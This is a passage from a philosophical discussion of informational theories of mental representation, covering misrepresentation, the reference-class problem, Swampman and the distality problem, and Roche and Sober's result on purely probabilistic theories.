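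This seems a good objection to Ryder, but it doesn't affect Dretske's later theory, on which learning gives each state its own function. Usher also objects that evolutionary theories have trouble explaining why a frog's cells should represent flies and not nutrients, and that they have yet to explain learned concepts such as *football*. But a defender of functions can agree that healthy systems make mistakes. An alarm whose function is to detect fires can respond to toast while working as designed. The two sides disagree about what makes the response to toast a *false* alarm. For Usher it is the order of the probabilities, which he bases more on the thinker's present dispositions than on its past.

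### Bees and droneflies

Artiga and Sebastián test this answer with the dronefly, a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee. Predators that avoid bees often leave droneflies alone as well. Suppose a predator has a state, R, that makes it keep away, and that bees and droneflies each trigger R 60% of the time. Droneflies are the commoner insect, making up 60% of the two together. The figures are then as follows:

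| Insect | Share of encounters | Forward probability | Share of all encounters in which it triggers R | Backward probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.4 |
| Dronefly | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.6 |

Intuitively, R represents bees and is wrong more often than right. But bees do not trigger R more reliably than droneflies do, so they fail the first condition. Artiga and Sebastián add that bees might even trigger R less reliably than droneflies do. As mimics spread, a smaller share of the insects that look like bees can sting, so predators have more reason to risk attacking them. Bees might then benefit from looking less like typical bees.

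The problem for Usher's theory is a mimic that is at least as likely as the original to trigger R. The theory does allow false tokens to outnumber true ones, as the danger example showed. If bees triggered R 61% of the time and droneflies 60%, bees would meet the first condition, although 60% of R's tokens would be false.

Artiga and Sebastián also object that Usher's theory makes content depend on how common things are, so that killing some bees could change what an animal's state represents. This seems mistaken. Killing some bees would not change the proportion of bees that trigger R, unless the predators adjusted their behaviour. It also would not change which representation is the best sign of a bee. The numbers of *other* insects can affect the second condition, so a version of the objection still holds, but the dronefly case does not depend on it.

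A defender of Usher could accept that R represents droneflies, at least where they are the better trigger. Rupert was willing to consider a similar result in his mate-recognition case. Artiga and Sebastián reply that the predator's behaviour would then make no sense. Droneflies are harmless food, so a state that meant *dronefly* would give the predator no reason to keep away. We can explain the avoidance if R means *bee*, or perhaps *dangerous animal*.

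Another possible reply is that R represents whatever looks like a bee, which is plausible for a simple predator. Artiga and Sebastián answer that people can certainly think about bees as such, even if most of the insects they take for bees are droneflies. The human case is less clear than they suggest, because people can look more closely. A person who counts an insect's wings will find two on a fly and four on a bee, so across all conditions bees probably trigger BEE more reliably, and Usher needs only a small difference. The predator is a harder case for him, since it may never examine the insect more closely.

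The dronefly is like the harmless murms in Buster's world. Dretske could exclude murms because only the furms' stings explained why Buster learned to flee. The same reasoning selects bees here, if the predator learned to keep away because bees stung it. But this reasoning relies on what happened to the predator *after* R occurred, which Usher's two conditions do not include.

### One representation for two things, two for one

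Usher's conditions pair representations with stimuli one to one, matching each with the one it shares the most information with. Artiga and Sebastián argue that real representations do not always pair with stimuli this way.

Their example of one representation with several contents comes from colour vision. The eye has three types of cone cell, each of which adds up the light energy it receives over a broad range of wavelengths. Two surfaces can therefore reflect quite different mixtures of light and still produce the same response, in which case they are called metamers. Suppose metamers C₁ and C₂ both trigger a state in the visual cortex, C₁ very slightly more reliably. Under the two conditions, the state can represent only C₁ and is false whenever C₂ triggers it, whereas Artiga and Sebastián think it represents both.

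For the opposite case, they consider a moving object that an infant can see and hear. One hypothesis in developmental psychology is that the infant follows the object better as it passes behind a screen when sight and sound carry the same information about its path. This suggests that a state in the visual cortex and one in the auditory cortex can represent the same path. But if the visual state is even slightly the better sign of the path, the second condition implies that the auditory state does not represent it. A theory of content should not make the hypothesis false by definition, whatever the evidence for it.

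An obvious repair is to allow ties, as Rupert did for jade. A representation would then refer to every stimulus tied for first, and several representations could share a stimulus if they were roughly equally good signs of it. Artiga and Sebastián reply that the probabilities in cases of real ambiguity or redundancy may be far from equal. They also argue that equal probabilities do not guarantee shared content. If ties count, the predator's state refers to both bees and droneflies, and it is never wrong about either.

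The second point is stronger. The two metamers could have the same forward probabilities as the two insects, 0.6 and 0.6, and the same backward probabilities. Yet we want to say that the colour state has two contents, while the predator's state has one content and many errors. No rule based only on these probabilities can give both answers. Usher could deny that the cases differ and accept that the predator's state means *bee or dronefly*, but he could not then explain why the predator's mistake makes it miss a meal.

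### Choosing the largest reduction in surprise

Weissglass has since proposed another information-based theory, on which a signal's content is the event whose surprise the signal reduces most. An event's surprise is –log₂ of its probability, so the content is the event whose probability the signal multiplies by the largest factor. In an invented barnyard, for example, a signal that occurs more often with ducks than with chickens can still mean *chicken* if it raises the probability of a chicken by a larger factor. Like Usher, Weissglass can therefore allow a signal to be wrong most of the time.

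Weissglass's factor, P(S|R) ÷ P(S), equals P(R|S) ÷ P(R) by the symmetry of pointwise mutual information, so ranking events by it gives the same order as Usher's first condition. The results can differ in practice, because Weissglass uses an event's average probability across all the signals, whether or not they are equally common. Weissglass's theory has no second condition, and it gives a signal a disjunctive content when two events tie for first place, with some allowance for noise. Bees and droneflies tie, so this theory also implies that the predator is right about both.

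Weissglass concedes that the theory does not explain how to divide the world into events, and expects the evolutionary history of a signalling system to help with that. Usher's theory needs such a division too. Whether MAMMAL represents anything depends on whether dogs, cows and mammals are all on the list of candidates, and mutual information cannot determine what goes on the list.

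## Which part of the history counts?

Applying Usher's conditions requires a list of candidate stimuli and a set of occasions over which to calculate the probabilities. The other three theories involve a similar choice, because each depends on a different part of the thinker's past. All four can conflict over a single hypothetical life.

The life is a variation on the case of John and the alligator. John forms a term, R, on meeting an alligator. While he is learning, both alligators and crocodiles trigger R, nothing else does, and nobody corrects him. Over his whole life he meets 10 alligators and 200 crocodiles:

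| Animal | Encounters | R occurs | R2 occurs | Some other term occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alligator | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Crocodile | 200 | 160 | 40 | 0 |
| Both together | 210 | 166 | 40 | 4 |

R2 is a second term that only crocodiles trigger. It might occur when John is close enough to see the lower teeth that a crocodile shows with its mouth shut.

### Four answers from one life

| Theory | Occasions that count | What R refers to |
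|---|---|---|
| Prinz | The first encounter | Alligators |
| Dretske (1981) | The learning period | Alligators or crocodiles |
| Rupert | Every encounter so far | Crocodiles |
| Usher | No fixed period | Nothing |

Prinz's answer relies on an alligator having caused John to form R. It also requires alligators to covary reliably with R, and 6 out of 10 may not be reliable enough. This condition concerns nearby possible worlds, but John's record is our best evidence of what would happen in them. If reliability required at least 7 out of 10, alligators would fail, but crocodilians, the order that includes both animals, would pass with 166 out of 210, or 0.79. The first alligator was also a crocodilian, so R would refer to crocodilians. On a more lenient standard, both kinds would meet both of Prinz's conditions. To keep his answer, he would have to prefer the narrower kind, although he needed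 the wider one to stop MONARCH from referring only to female monarchs.

For Dretske, R means *alligator or crocodile* because the probability of an alligator or a crocodile, given R, was 1 during the learning period, while the probability of each animal alone was lower. "Crocodilian" also had a probability of 1, but it is less specific because it includes caimans. If even one crocodile triggered R during learning, R has this disjunctive meaning, and nothing that happens afterwards can change it. This answer assumes that learning ended, which Fodor doubted, and that a floating log could not easily have triggered R before then.

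Rupert compares success rates, which are 0.80 for crocodiles, 0.60 for alligators and 0.79 for crocodilians. The four alligators that did not trigger R must have triggered some other term, such as LOG, because an encounter that triggers no term does not count. If John had thought nothing at all on seeing them, the rate for alligators would be 6 out of 6, and R would refer to alligators.

Crocodiles' lead over alligators is also not statistically significant. If the two were equally good at triggering R, the ten alligators would still do this badly about 13% of the time. By the rule for ties, 0.80 and 0.79 are surely "roughly equal". Since crocodilians are a natural kind by Rupert's standard, R would then refer to all of them. So R refers only to crocodiles if we simply pick the highest success rate and ignore Rupert's refinements.

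On Usher's theory, in the strict form that Artiga and Sebastián give it, crocodiles are the only thing R could represent, because they have the highest forward probability. But R must also be the best sign of crocodiles, and R2 is a better one. The probability of a crocodile is 0.96 (160 out of 166) given R and 1 given R2. So R represents nothing, while R2 represents crocodiles even though it misses four out of five of them.

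This result depends on the pointwise measure. Suppose John also meets 790 other things, none of which triggers R or R2. On the averaged measure that Eliasmith prefers, R then shares 0.45 bits with crocodiles and R2 shares only 0.10. But R shares even more, 0.49 bits, with alligators and crocodiles taken together, so Eliasmith's measure gives Dretske's answer.

If John, at forty, sees a crocodile and R occurs, he is wrong according to Prinz and right according to Dretske and Rupert, while on Usher's theory he has not thought anything that could be right or wrong. More facts about John's life would not settle which answer is correct, because the theories disagree about which facts are relevant. If John had met a crocodile first and the totals had stayed the same, only Prinz's answer would change. If he had met all the crocodiles after he finished learning, only Dretske's answer would change,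 provided that no crocodile could easily have turned up sooner. If R2 were replaced with a term that many other animals also trigger, R would represent crocodiles on Usher's theory too, and the other three answers would stay the same.

### Which occasions set the probabilities?

A probability is relative to a class of occasions, and a different class can give a different probability. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right class the reference-class problem. It affects Dretske's theory through the conditions he holds fixed, but it is worse for Rupert's and Usher's theories, which compare probabilities that may be close.

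One choice is which period to count. Rupert calculates a success rate up to a particular time, so a term's extension can change as the thinker gets older. Suppose that John grew up in Florida, where both animals live. By the age of ten he had met 5 alligators, 4 of which triggered R, and 20 crocodiles, 12 of which did. Alligators were then ahead by 0.80 to 0.60. After that, only 2 of 5 alligators triggered R, compared with 148 of 180 crocodiles. These figures add up to the totals in the table, but under Rupert's rule R referred to alligators when John was ten and to crocodiles by the end of his life. Counting only from his tenth birthday would give a third set of rates. Rupert's rule is to count everything so far, but he does not explain why encounters in a distant childhood should count as much as last year's.

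The conditions in which John meets the animals matter as well. Here is another way of filling in the same totals:

| Light | Alligators that trigger R | Crocodiles that trigger R |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 2 of 2 (1.00) | 150 of 160 (0.94) |
| Dusk | 4 of 8 (0.50) | 10 of 40 (0.25) |
| All encounters | 6 of 10 (0.60) | 160 of 200 (0.80) |

Alligators are more likely than crocodiles to trigger R by day and also at dusk, but crocodiles are more likely to trigger it overall, because John met most of his alligators in bad light. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Forward probabilities may not depend on how *many* alligators John meets, but they do depend on where and when he meets them. If we use the overall probabilities, what R means depends partly on the time of day when John met the animals.

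Ruth Millikan, a philosopher who explains content by biological function, raised a related objection, that nobody could count all the possible situations that bear on a disposition. Usher replies that only the order of the probabilities matters, so neuroscientists can in practice test in a "neutral context", where conditions that favour one stimulus balance those that favour another. This is a good answer to a practical objection, but in John's case the choice of a neutral context decides the result. If we give day and dusk equal weight, alligators have a forward probability of 0.75 and crocodiles 0.59, the reverse of the order in the totals. Adding a third condition, such as fog, may change the order again. We could count only the conditions in which John sees well enough to use R properly, but "properly" already assumes something about what R means.

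Roche and Sober point out that theories of this kind require the probabilities to exist, even if we lack the data to estimate them. They do not say which objective interpretation of probability to adopt. Switching from frequencies to propensities, which are tendencies of a set-up to produce a result, would not remove the difficulty, because John would have different propensities to token R in response to a crocodile by day and at dusk.

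The choice of period would not matter if John's life were statistically stable. Shannon's theory of communication assumes that a source is *ergodic*, which means roughly that observed frequencies settle, in the long run, on probabilities that do not change. Any long enough stretch of John's life would then give the same figures. Isaac (2017), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, considers what happens when this assumption fails. The observed sample may be too small, which limits what we know about the probabilities. But the probabilities themselves may also change, so that the ones that fixed a signal's content no longer hold when the signal occurs. Isaac suggests that a signal could then misrepresent the world in a way that a naturalist can accept.

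On this suggestion, R might get its content from the probabilities of John's childhood and be in error when it occurs in a place where those probabilities no longer hold. But Isaac is describing a weaker kind of content than reference. For him, a signal's content is the set of changes it makes to the probabilities of other events, so smoke from smouldering grass is not in error merely because there is no fire. He also leaves open how the details would work in a changing world. We would still have to say which of John's earlier years fixed the content of R, and the learning period is an awkward choice because his responses change fastest then.

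### The case for origins

The usual reason for letting history fix content is the Twin Earth case, in which two people respond alike to chemically different liquids, H₂O and XYZ. If only present responses matter, both people mean the same thing by "water". Usher accepts this consequence. He argues that, for all we know, water in Europe differs from water in America in some elementary particle that has no effect on its properties. A historical theory would then imply that Europeans and Americans have no common content when they think about water. The example seems too weak to support his conclusion. Chemists would have good reason to distinguish H₂O from XYZ, but no reason to recognise two kinds of water if the particle made no difference to any property.

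Cases in which a thinker loses an ability give historical theories better support. Suppose that John goes blind at sixty, so that crocodiles no longer trigger R by sight. He still remembers the ones he saw and still worries about them, and it would be odd if R had stopped referring when he lost his sight. Or suppose that a stroke alters his brain so that handbags trigger R more reliably than crocodiles do. On a theory based on present responses, R now refers to handbags or, if he has a better term for handbags, to nothing. Either way, the theory implies that he isn't mistaken when he runs away from a handbag. A historical theory allows that he has mistaken it for a crocodile.

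These cases show why history might matter, but not why the first moment should. The best argument for the first moment is that it keeps reference stable. Nothing that happens later can change which animal John met first, so he can have different beliefs about the same thing at five and at fifty. On Rupert's theory, R's reference in the Florida example changed at some point after John's tenth birthday, and he need not have noticed.

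A theory can also make content too stable. Artiga objects that Prinz's theory cannot allow for gradual change of meaning. Usher gives an example from neuroscience. Freedman and colleagues trained monkeys to sort pictures of cats and dogs, and found cells in the prefrontal cortex that responded to cats. The monkeys then learned a different task, for which other features of the animals mattered. According to Usher, some cells that had responded to cats now responded to animals with long legs. He thinks a historical theory implies that these cells still represent cats, because their connection with cats had lasted longest, and he thinks this is plainly wrong.

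A defender of history could reply that the most recent training is what counts. Usher answers that this concedes his point, since the latest training seems to matter only because the cell now responds to what it was trained on. Usher's answer overlooks a difference between retraining and a stroke. Both can change what a cell responds to, but only retraining does so *because* of how the cell's activity was related to the animals in the pictures. Dretske can treat the new task as another learning period that gives the cell a new content, and treat the effects of the stroke as errors. Prinz can't make this distinction without saying that a new concept has formed. The comparison favours the view that a period of learning determines content, rather than a first encounter or present responses, provided that a thinker can have more than one such period.

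### Swampman

The philosopher Donald Davidson devised a thought experiment that challenges any appeal to history. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces a creature that matches John molecule for molecule. This creature, Swampman, walks out of the water, sees a crocodile on the bank, and backs away. His brain is in the same state as John's would be, and he would give the same explanation for moving. Many people conclude that he believes there is a crocodile in front of him. But neither a crocodile nor anything else outside him played any part in forming his version of R.

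The case affects Prinz, Dretske and Rupert differently. According to Artiga, Prinz adopted covariation partly so that Swampman could have concepts, since crocodiles would trigger Swampman's R just as they would trigger John's. But under the incipient-cause condition, Swampman lacks those concepts, because lightning caused his R to form and does not generally trigger it. He can acquire a concept of crocodiles only if he forms a new one, or if Prinz counts the cause of the first token instead of the cause of the concept's formation.

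On Dretske's theory, Swampman's R has no content until learning gives it a role. This may take some time, because R already works well and he has little left to learn. On Rupert's theory, the delay is short. Before Swampman sees anything, every kind has a success rate of 0 for R, so no kind has a higher rate than the others. The first crocodile he sees raises the rate for crocodiles to 1 out of 1, which gives R its content. Rupert could avoid even this delay by counting merely possible encounters, but he would then have to count possible electrodes as well.

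Usher names Millikan and Karen Neander, who also explains content by biological function, as two philosophers who accept that Swampman has no beliefs. One way to defend this position is by analogy with the photograph of Judy. If lightning had scorched a perfect likeness of her onto paper, the result would not be a photograph *of* Judy, because she had no part in producing it. If a mental representation gets its content in a similar way, an accidental duplicate of John's brain should not have John's contents.

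Another defence is that a theory of content should explain actual thinkers and need not match our intuitions about a creature that will never exist. Rupert does not discuss Swampman in his 1999 paper, but he argues there that meaning may not be what people take it to be, and that we should judge a theory of extension by whether it serves successful psychological explanations. This standard helps his theory less than it seems to, because a psychologist who tested Swampman would predict his movements perfectly well by supposing that he thinks there is a crocodile on the bank.

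Dretske has a better answer to the psychologist. John backs away because of what R indicated while he was learning, so R's content helps explain why R leads to retreat. No such history explains Swampman's retreat, which suits the presence of a crocodile only by coincidence. On Dretske's view, a psychologist who attributed beliefs to Swampman would predict his retreat without explaining it. Denying Swampman beliefs therefore follows from Dretske's account of what content does. Prinz has no comparable account, so the denial is harder for him to defend.

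Usher accepts the popular view that Swampman means what we mean by "water", since he can identify water as well as we can. If John's R represents nothing, neither does Swampman's. But Swampman's present abilities do not give him contents independently of his surroundings. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes him in a place with no oxygen, no familiar natural kinds, and light too chaotic to carry information about distant objects. Even people who sympathise with Swampman would be inclined to say that he has few or no contents there. His responses have probabilities only relative to some environment, and he has no past to indicate which one. If Usher uses Swampman's current environment, moving Swampman may change what he means. Using John's environment instead would bring in a history that Swampman does not have.

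## Do these theories reach distal causes?

Every crocodile in John's past affected him through his senses, whichever part of that past we count. Likewise, every dog that makes a child's representation R fire while she is learning does so through a pattern on her retina. Counting only part of the history can therefore exclude stray causes of R, such as foxes, but not intermediate causes, such as retinal patterns.

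The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about theories that appeal to normal conditions. In good light and with a clear view, nobody mistakes a fox for a dog, but dogs still cause R through retinal projections, so R could mean those projections. Ruling out retinal projections would not be enough either, since R might still mean some complex function of all the intermediate causes together.

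### Why the pattern has the higher forward probability

Let p be the sort of retinal pattern that dogs usually make. Suppose that p screens off the dog from R, so that once we know whether p is present, the dog makes no further difference to whether R fires. A dog either produces p or does not, so

P(R|dog) = P(p|dog) × P(R|p) + P(not-p|dog) × P(R|not-p).

The dog's forward probability is therefore an average of P(R|p) and P(R|not-p), and the weights depend on how often dogs produce p. Suppose that dogs produce p 90% of the time (the rest are in the dark or behind the sofa), and that R fires 95% of the time when p is present and 2% of the time when it is absent. Then

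P(R|dog) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.857.

The figure for the pattern is 0.95, which is 0.093 higher than the figure for dogs. This gap is the share of dogs that fail to produce p (0.1) multiplied by the difference that p makes to R (0.93). The gap would shrink if dogs produced p more reliably, but the two figures would be equal only if dogs always produced p, and the figure for dogs could never be higher. An earlier, later or longer learning period would change the figures but not their order.

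If a dog can also cause R by barking, the retinal pattern alone does not screen off the dog from R, and dogs might have the higher forward probability. But the argument still applies to the total stimulation of the child's eyes and ears, since the dog can cause R only through that stimulation.

The dog still ranks below at least one pattern if we split p into narrower ones, as one might want to do because a poodle's face and a running greyhound look quite different. If R responds to each of ten narrower patterns 95% of the time, each has a forward probability of 0.95, and the dog ranks below all ten. If R responds to some better than others, the best of them has a forward probability above 0.95.

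Splitting p does affect backward probabilities. Suppose a dog is present on 1,000 out of 10,000 occasions and produces p on 900 of those 1,000, while things like cardboard cut-outs produce p on another 100 occasions. R then fires 1,130 times.

| Candidate | Forward probability | Backward probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.857 | 0.758 |
| Pattern p | 0.95 | 0.841 |
| One of ten equally common narrower patterns | 0.95 | 0.084 |

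When R fires, a dog is much more likely to be present than any one of the narrower patterns. Roche and Sober, who credit a referee with this idea, reply that the disjunction of all the patterns may still be more probable than a dog. In this example it is, because the disjunction is just p. A theorist who relies on backward probabilities also no longer has a way to exclude *dog or fox*.

### Dretske on the objects of perception

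Roche and Sober trace the distality problem back at least to David Armstrong's 1968 book and Dretske's 1981 book. Armstrong returned to proximal stimuli in his 1983 commentary on Dretske's précis. In the précis, Dretske holds that we perceive the things our experience carries information about, not the experience itself. *Objects of Perception* (2015) calls this a hybrid theory because it combines physical interaction with a kind of sensory representation that is not yet mental. The theory respects the ban on intentions, but experience also carries information about the retina, so something else must determine that we perceive the dog rather than the retina.

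An example from Dretske's *Sensation and Perception* (1981) shows the difficulty. He describes a device that tells new drivers when to change gear. A speedometer registers the car's speed, and a converter sounds one of four tones depending on the reading. The third tone sounds for readings from 25 to 49 miles per hour, and Dretske takes it to carry the information that the car's speed is in that range, which it does while the speedometer works. But the tone also carries the information that the *pointer* is in that range, and if the speedometer jammed, the tone would still depend on the pointer's position, whatever the car's speed.

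This is true in general of signals that meet Dretske's requirement of a probability of 1. Roche and Sober prove that if R makes it certain that a dog is present, R also makes p certain. Suppose that R sometimes fired without p. When p is absent, a dog makes no difference to whether R fires, so R could guarantee a dog only if a dog were present whenever p was absent. A dog would also have to be present whenever p was present, because otherwise R could fire in response to p without a dog. There would then always be a dog, and R would carry no information about dogs, since Dretske requires that their presence not be certain beforehand.

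Dretske's rule that a structure's content is the most specific information it carries does not obviously favor the dog over p, the pattern on the child's retina. While his channel conditions hold, p guarantees that a dog is present, but a dog can be present without p, as when it is behind the sofa. The information about p is therefore more specific. Dretske's definition compares only information about a single object, s, but this excludes p, a fact about the retina, only if we have already decided that s is the dog.

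Dretske has a better answer in the précis, where he points out that indefinitely many sensory inputs can lead to the same belief because they carry the same information, although they may have no physical property in common. If R fires at the poodle's face, the running greyhound and the back of a spaniel, it does not carry the information that any particular one of these patterns is on the retina, but it may carry the information that a dog is present. This rules out each narrow pattern as R's content, but not the whole range of patterns, p. Dretske could reply that p is not a genuine rival, because its members are united only by being produced by dogs, so anyone who describes p has already mentioned dogs. This is the most promising part of the 1981 account. However, the patterns are also alike in triggering R, and the reply does not exclude the content *dog-looking thing*.

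Learning contributes little to this answer. According to Dretske, a child who can't yet identify daffodils may be getting more information from them than her short-sighted teacher is. When she learns what a daffodil is, she changes how she codes information that was already reaching her. So that information must be about daffodils, not her retina, before the learning starts. Varied lessons make R independent of any single pattern, but only by making it respond to more patterns.

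Dretske's test for telling water from oxygen, offering the child rust, even gives the wrong result for dogs. The equivalent test is to show her a cut-out, which produces p without a dog, and then hide a dog behind the sofa. R fires at the cut-out but not at the hidden dog, so by this test she has become sensitive to the pattern rather than to dogs.

### New cues and successful behaviour

Learning plays a larger part in Dretske's 1986 paper, *Misrepresentation*. Suppose that an animal can detect a predator by its shape or its smell, and that either triggers R. R then indicates shape-or-smell, but neither one alone. If the animal can also learn new cues, a rustle in the grass might trigger R too a month later. The proximal stimuli that trigger R keep changing while the predator stays the same, so over the animal's whole life, R seems better described as indicating the predator than as indicating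 any list of stimuli.

This argument depends partly on history, because learning keeps the list open. But a critic can point out that the list is complete at any given moment. R indicated shape-or-smell on 1 June and shape-or-smell-or-rustle on 1 July, so perhaps its content changed in between. Dretske can answer that the rustle joined the list *because* predators make rustles, so the predator explains the whole series of lists. This is a good answer, but it relies on what explains R's correlations, not just on the correlations.

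Schulte has since proposed that a perceptual representation has distal content only if a constancy mechanism produced it. Such a mechanism keeps track of an object's size or colour while the stimulus varies. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* objects that the core of this proposal is a restricted version of Dretske's 1986 solution, and that Schulte doesn't argue for the restriction. Other theorists appeal to biological functions, or to Fodor's asymmetric dependence, on which other things trigger R only because dogs do.

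Dretske's 1988 theory explains why learning recruits a state by what the state indicates. Murms look like furms, so we can suppose that the same sort of retinal pattern came before every firing of Buster's state C while he was learning to flee. C is then perfectly correlated with the pattern and only imperfectly correlated with furms. But it was the furms that stung him, so C's relation to furms explains the recruitment, and its relation to the pattern does not explain it without the furms. Of the proposals in the four theories, this one makes the best case that learning history can make a state represent distal causes rather than sensory stimulation. It relies on what happened *after* C fired as well as on what made it fire.

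A critic may reply that stings, too, affect Buster through his nerves. Perhaps learning recruited C because it indicated that pain was coming, in which case C is about the future state of his own skin. Dretske could answer that running away prevents the pain only because it puts distance between Buster and the furm, so nobody could explain why running works and standing still doesn't without mentioning where the furm is. This seems right for Buster, but it helps less with a child who learns about dogs from a picture book. Her father says "yes" to a photograph as readily as to a dog, and the lesson is the same whichever of them produced the pattern.

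Artiga and Sebastián also think that functions might give informational theories the distal contents they need. But if R represents a distal cause while correlating best with its proximal one, they find it unclear whether information still plays an important role in the theory. It does in Dretske's 1988 theory, because C had to correlate with furms well enough for fleeing to be beneficial, though not better than with anything else.

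### Prinz and dogs that look different

Prinz's incipient-cause condition does not distinguish the dog from the retinal pattern p. The first dog caused the child's concept to form only by producing this pattern on her retina, so the pattern was an incipient cause too. Such patterns would also trigger the concept in nearby worlds, more reliably than dogs would. Prinz claims that covariation excludes retinal images. He is right about retinal images in general, since most of them don't make anyone think of dogs, but the rival to dogs here is p, which does trigger the concept.

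Prinz also has a semantic marker for kinds, which tests whether dogs would still cause the concept if they looked different. This test fails here, as it did with water, because such dogs would not activate a concept made of perceptual memories. Artiga's more general version fails in the same way. The dog and the pattern were both present when the concept originated, and the added test then wrongly selects the pattern.

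Prinz might do better to imagine that the appearance of dogs changes slowly. As it changed, the child would add new memories to her dog file, and after some years dogs would trigger the concept without producing any of the original patterns. The test would then favour dogs, but this result would depend on learning after the concept's origin, and Prinz gives such learning no part in fixing reference.

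### The wrong distality objection

Usher's and Rupert's theories avoid a different problem, which is that a naive informational theory makes a state represent anything whose probability it raises. Artiga and Sebastián point out that activity in the eye's light-sensitive cells makes it more probable that photons are striking the retina, but also that it is sunny, that the person is awake and that the shops are open. Usher removes this indeterminacy by selecting the candidate with the strongest statistical connection to the state.

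Artiga and Sebastián object that the selected candidate is usually too close to the state. Their example is the fusiform face area, a brain region that neuroscientists usually take to represent faces. Suppose a network in this area responds to faces more than to anything else in the person's surroundings. Structures in the thalamus, an earlier stage of visual processing, are also active whenever a face is in view. The network will normally depend on these structures more than on faces, so Usher's theory implies that the network represents activity in the thalamus. Artiga and Sebastián call this the *wrong distality attribution problem*.

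Artiga and Sebastián doubt that a network that means *face* will correlate better with faces than with things that merely look like faces, as a defender might claim. They argue that people identify faces by detecting face-looking things, and identify face-looking things by detecting certain features. At each step, the network correlates at least as well with the item nearer to it in the causal chain. The same reasoning applies all the way to whatever finally triggers the network, which is often another brain state.

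Usher's second condition, that R be the best sign of dogs among the thinker's representations, makes no difference. R may well meet it, but dogs still fail the first condition because p has a higher forward probability. Roche and Sober confirm in a note that their proof covers the version with both conditions. Usher could insist that only objects are candidates, but this would exclude the pattern by stipulation and leave dog-looking objects as candidates. His 2004 restriction to kinds "known by the network" looks more promising, since few people know anything about their retinal patterns, but it probably does not exclude them. The visual system has cells that respond to such patterns and are probably better signs of them than R is. On Usher's theory those cells would represent the patterns, which makes the patterns "known" in the only sense he can use.

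To solve this problem, Eliasmith excludes any cause that an internal computation connects to the representation, if the computation accounts for the statistical dependence between them. Artiga and Sebastián reply that, on a common view, computations operate on representations, so we would have to know which states are representations before we could apply the rule. The rule also fails to exclude photons and dog-looking things, because they are outside the head, and it wrongly excludes states of the brain or body that some brain states do represent.

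The same arithmetic applies to Rupert's success rates as to forward probabilities. Suppose that 100 dogs have made a child think of something. Of these, 90 produced the pattern p, which triggered DOG 86 times, and the other 10, half hidden by a hedge, triggered other terms. The success rate of dogs is 0.86, while that of the pattern is 0.96 if we count only the occasions when dogs produced it. Rupert therefore needs his restriction to natural kinds to exclude the pattern. Artiga and Sebastián think this creates a dilemma. If photons or neural states in early vision are natural kinds, the problem remains. If they are not, Rupert has excluded by definition some things that mental states do represent. They suspect he faces the first problem, because he accepts any kind that is useful in a successful non-intentional science.

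Rupert can resist this for retinal patterns, since the patterns that dogs make probably have too little in common to count as a kind in physics or physiology. But somewhere between the retina and DOG, the child's brain has to bring these patterns together in a single state, and a neuroscientist would have good reason to treat that state as a kind. The better her brain is at grouping the patterns, the stronger a rival to dogs that state becomes. On the other side of the dilemma, Rupert could say that an eye doctor's concept of a retinal pattern depends on intentions, which take it outside BT1. That would not help with a basic state by which one part of the brain represents another. Either way, the thinker's encounters only rank the candidates that Rupert's restriction allows.

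### Roche and Sober's result

Artiga and Sebastián assert that mental states depend more on proximal causes than on distal ones. Roche and Sober prove a similar result for a large family of theories. They call a theory *purely probabilistic* if it determines content only from a list of candidate causes and the probabilities that relate them to R. They set two tests.

In the disjunction test, X (say, a dog) and Y (say, a fox) cannot both be present, each sometimes occurs together with R, and it is not certain that either is present. A theory passes if, on at least one set of probabilities that fits this description, R represents X but neither Y nor X-or-Y.

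The distality test uses a causal chain from a distal cause to X, then to a proximal cause, and finally to R. Each member raises the probability of every later member, and each intermediate member screens off the earlier ones from the later ones. A theory passes if, for at least one set of probabilities that meets these conditions, it implies that R represents X and not the distal or proximal cause.

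These are easy tests, because the probabilities do not have to be realistic. Roche and Sober accordingly treat a failure as fatal to a theory and a pass as a minor victory. They start with these theories:

| Theory | R represents X if and only if | Disjunction test | Distality test |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | R makes X certain | Fails | Fails |
| T2 | X makes R certain | Passes | Fails |
| T3/T4 | R and X raise each other's probability | Passes | Fails |
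| T5 | X has the highest backward probability | Fails | Passes |
| T6 | X has the highest forward probability | Passes | Fails |
| T7 | R raises the probability of X more than that of any rival | Passes | Fails |
| T8 | X raises the probability of R more than any rival does | Passes | Fails |

T3 and T4 are equivalent, so there are seven distinct theories. In T7 and T8, the size of an increase is the later probability minus the earlier one.

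Dretske's 1981 theory is closest to T1, but adds the requirement from T3/T4 that R raise the probability of X. Rupert's is T6 restricted to natural kinds. Usher's and Eliasmith's theories resemble T8, except that they measure the increase as a ratio, which makes T8 equivalent to T6. Prinz's theory is not in the scheme, and his incipient-cause condition would not fit it, because being the first cause is not a matter of probability. Dretske's 1988 theory does not fit the scheme either.

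The averaging argument given earlier shows why T6 fails the distality test. Roche and Sober treat Dretske's learning period as restricting the occasions from which we calculate the probabilities in T1. But their result holds for *every* set of probabilities that fits the chain, and a different period only supplies a different set. So if a theory uses history only to decide which probabilities count, then unless it is T5, no choice of history will make it include the dog in the content without also including the pattern or favoring it.

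T5 does pass the distality test. In the example that Roche and Sober use to show this, the probability of X given R is 0.676, and that of the proximal cause is 0.632. The proximal cause never occurs without X in this example, so the difference comes entirely from occasions when R occurred with X present but the proximal cause absent. By the screening-off condition, X made no difference to R on those occasions. If X is a dog, T5 gives the right answer because an unseen dog happened to be present when R misfired, which seems a poor reason for R to be about dogs.

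Roche and Sober form 120 theories by joining two or more of the seven with "and", and another 120 by joining them with "or", but none of the 240 passes both the disjunction test and the distality test. In an "and" theory, X has to satisfy every component. If T5 is a component, the theory fails the disjunction test, because X-or-Y always has a higher backward probability than X. If T2, T6, T7 or T8 is a component, the theory fails the distality test. That leaves only T1 combined with T3/T4, which fails the disjunction test because R does not make X certain. An "or" theory is too permissive, because it accepts whatever any of its components accepts. Joining T5 to T6, for example, lets in both X-or-Y and the proximal cause.

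### Three responses

Roche and Sober consider three ways of avoiding this result. One is to weaken the theories. If a theory offers only a sufficient condition for R to represent X, it cannot rule anything out, so it fails both tests. If it offers only a necessary condition, the results in the table stay the same.

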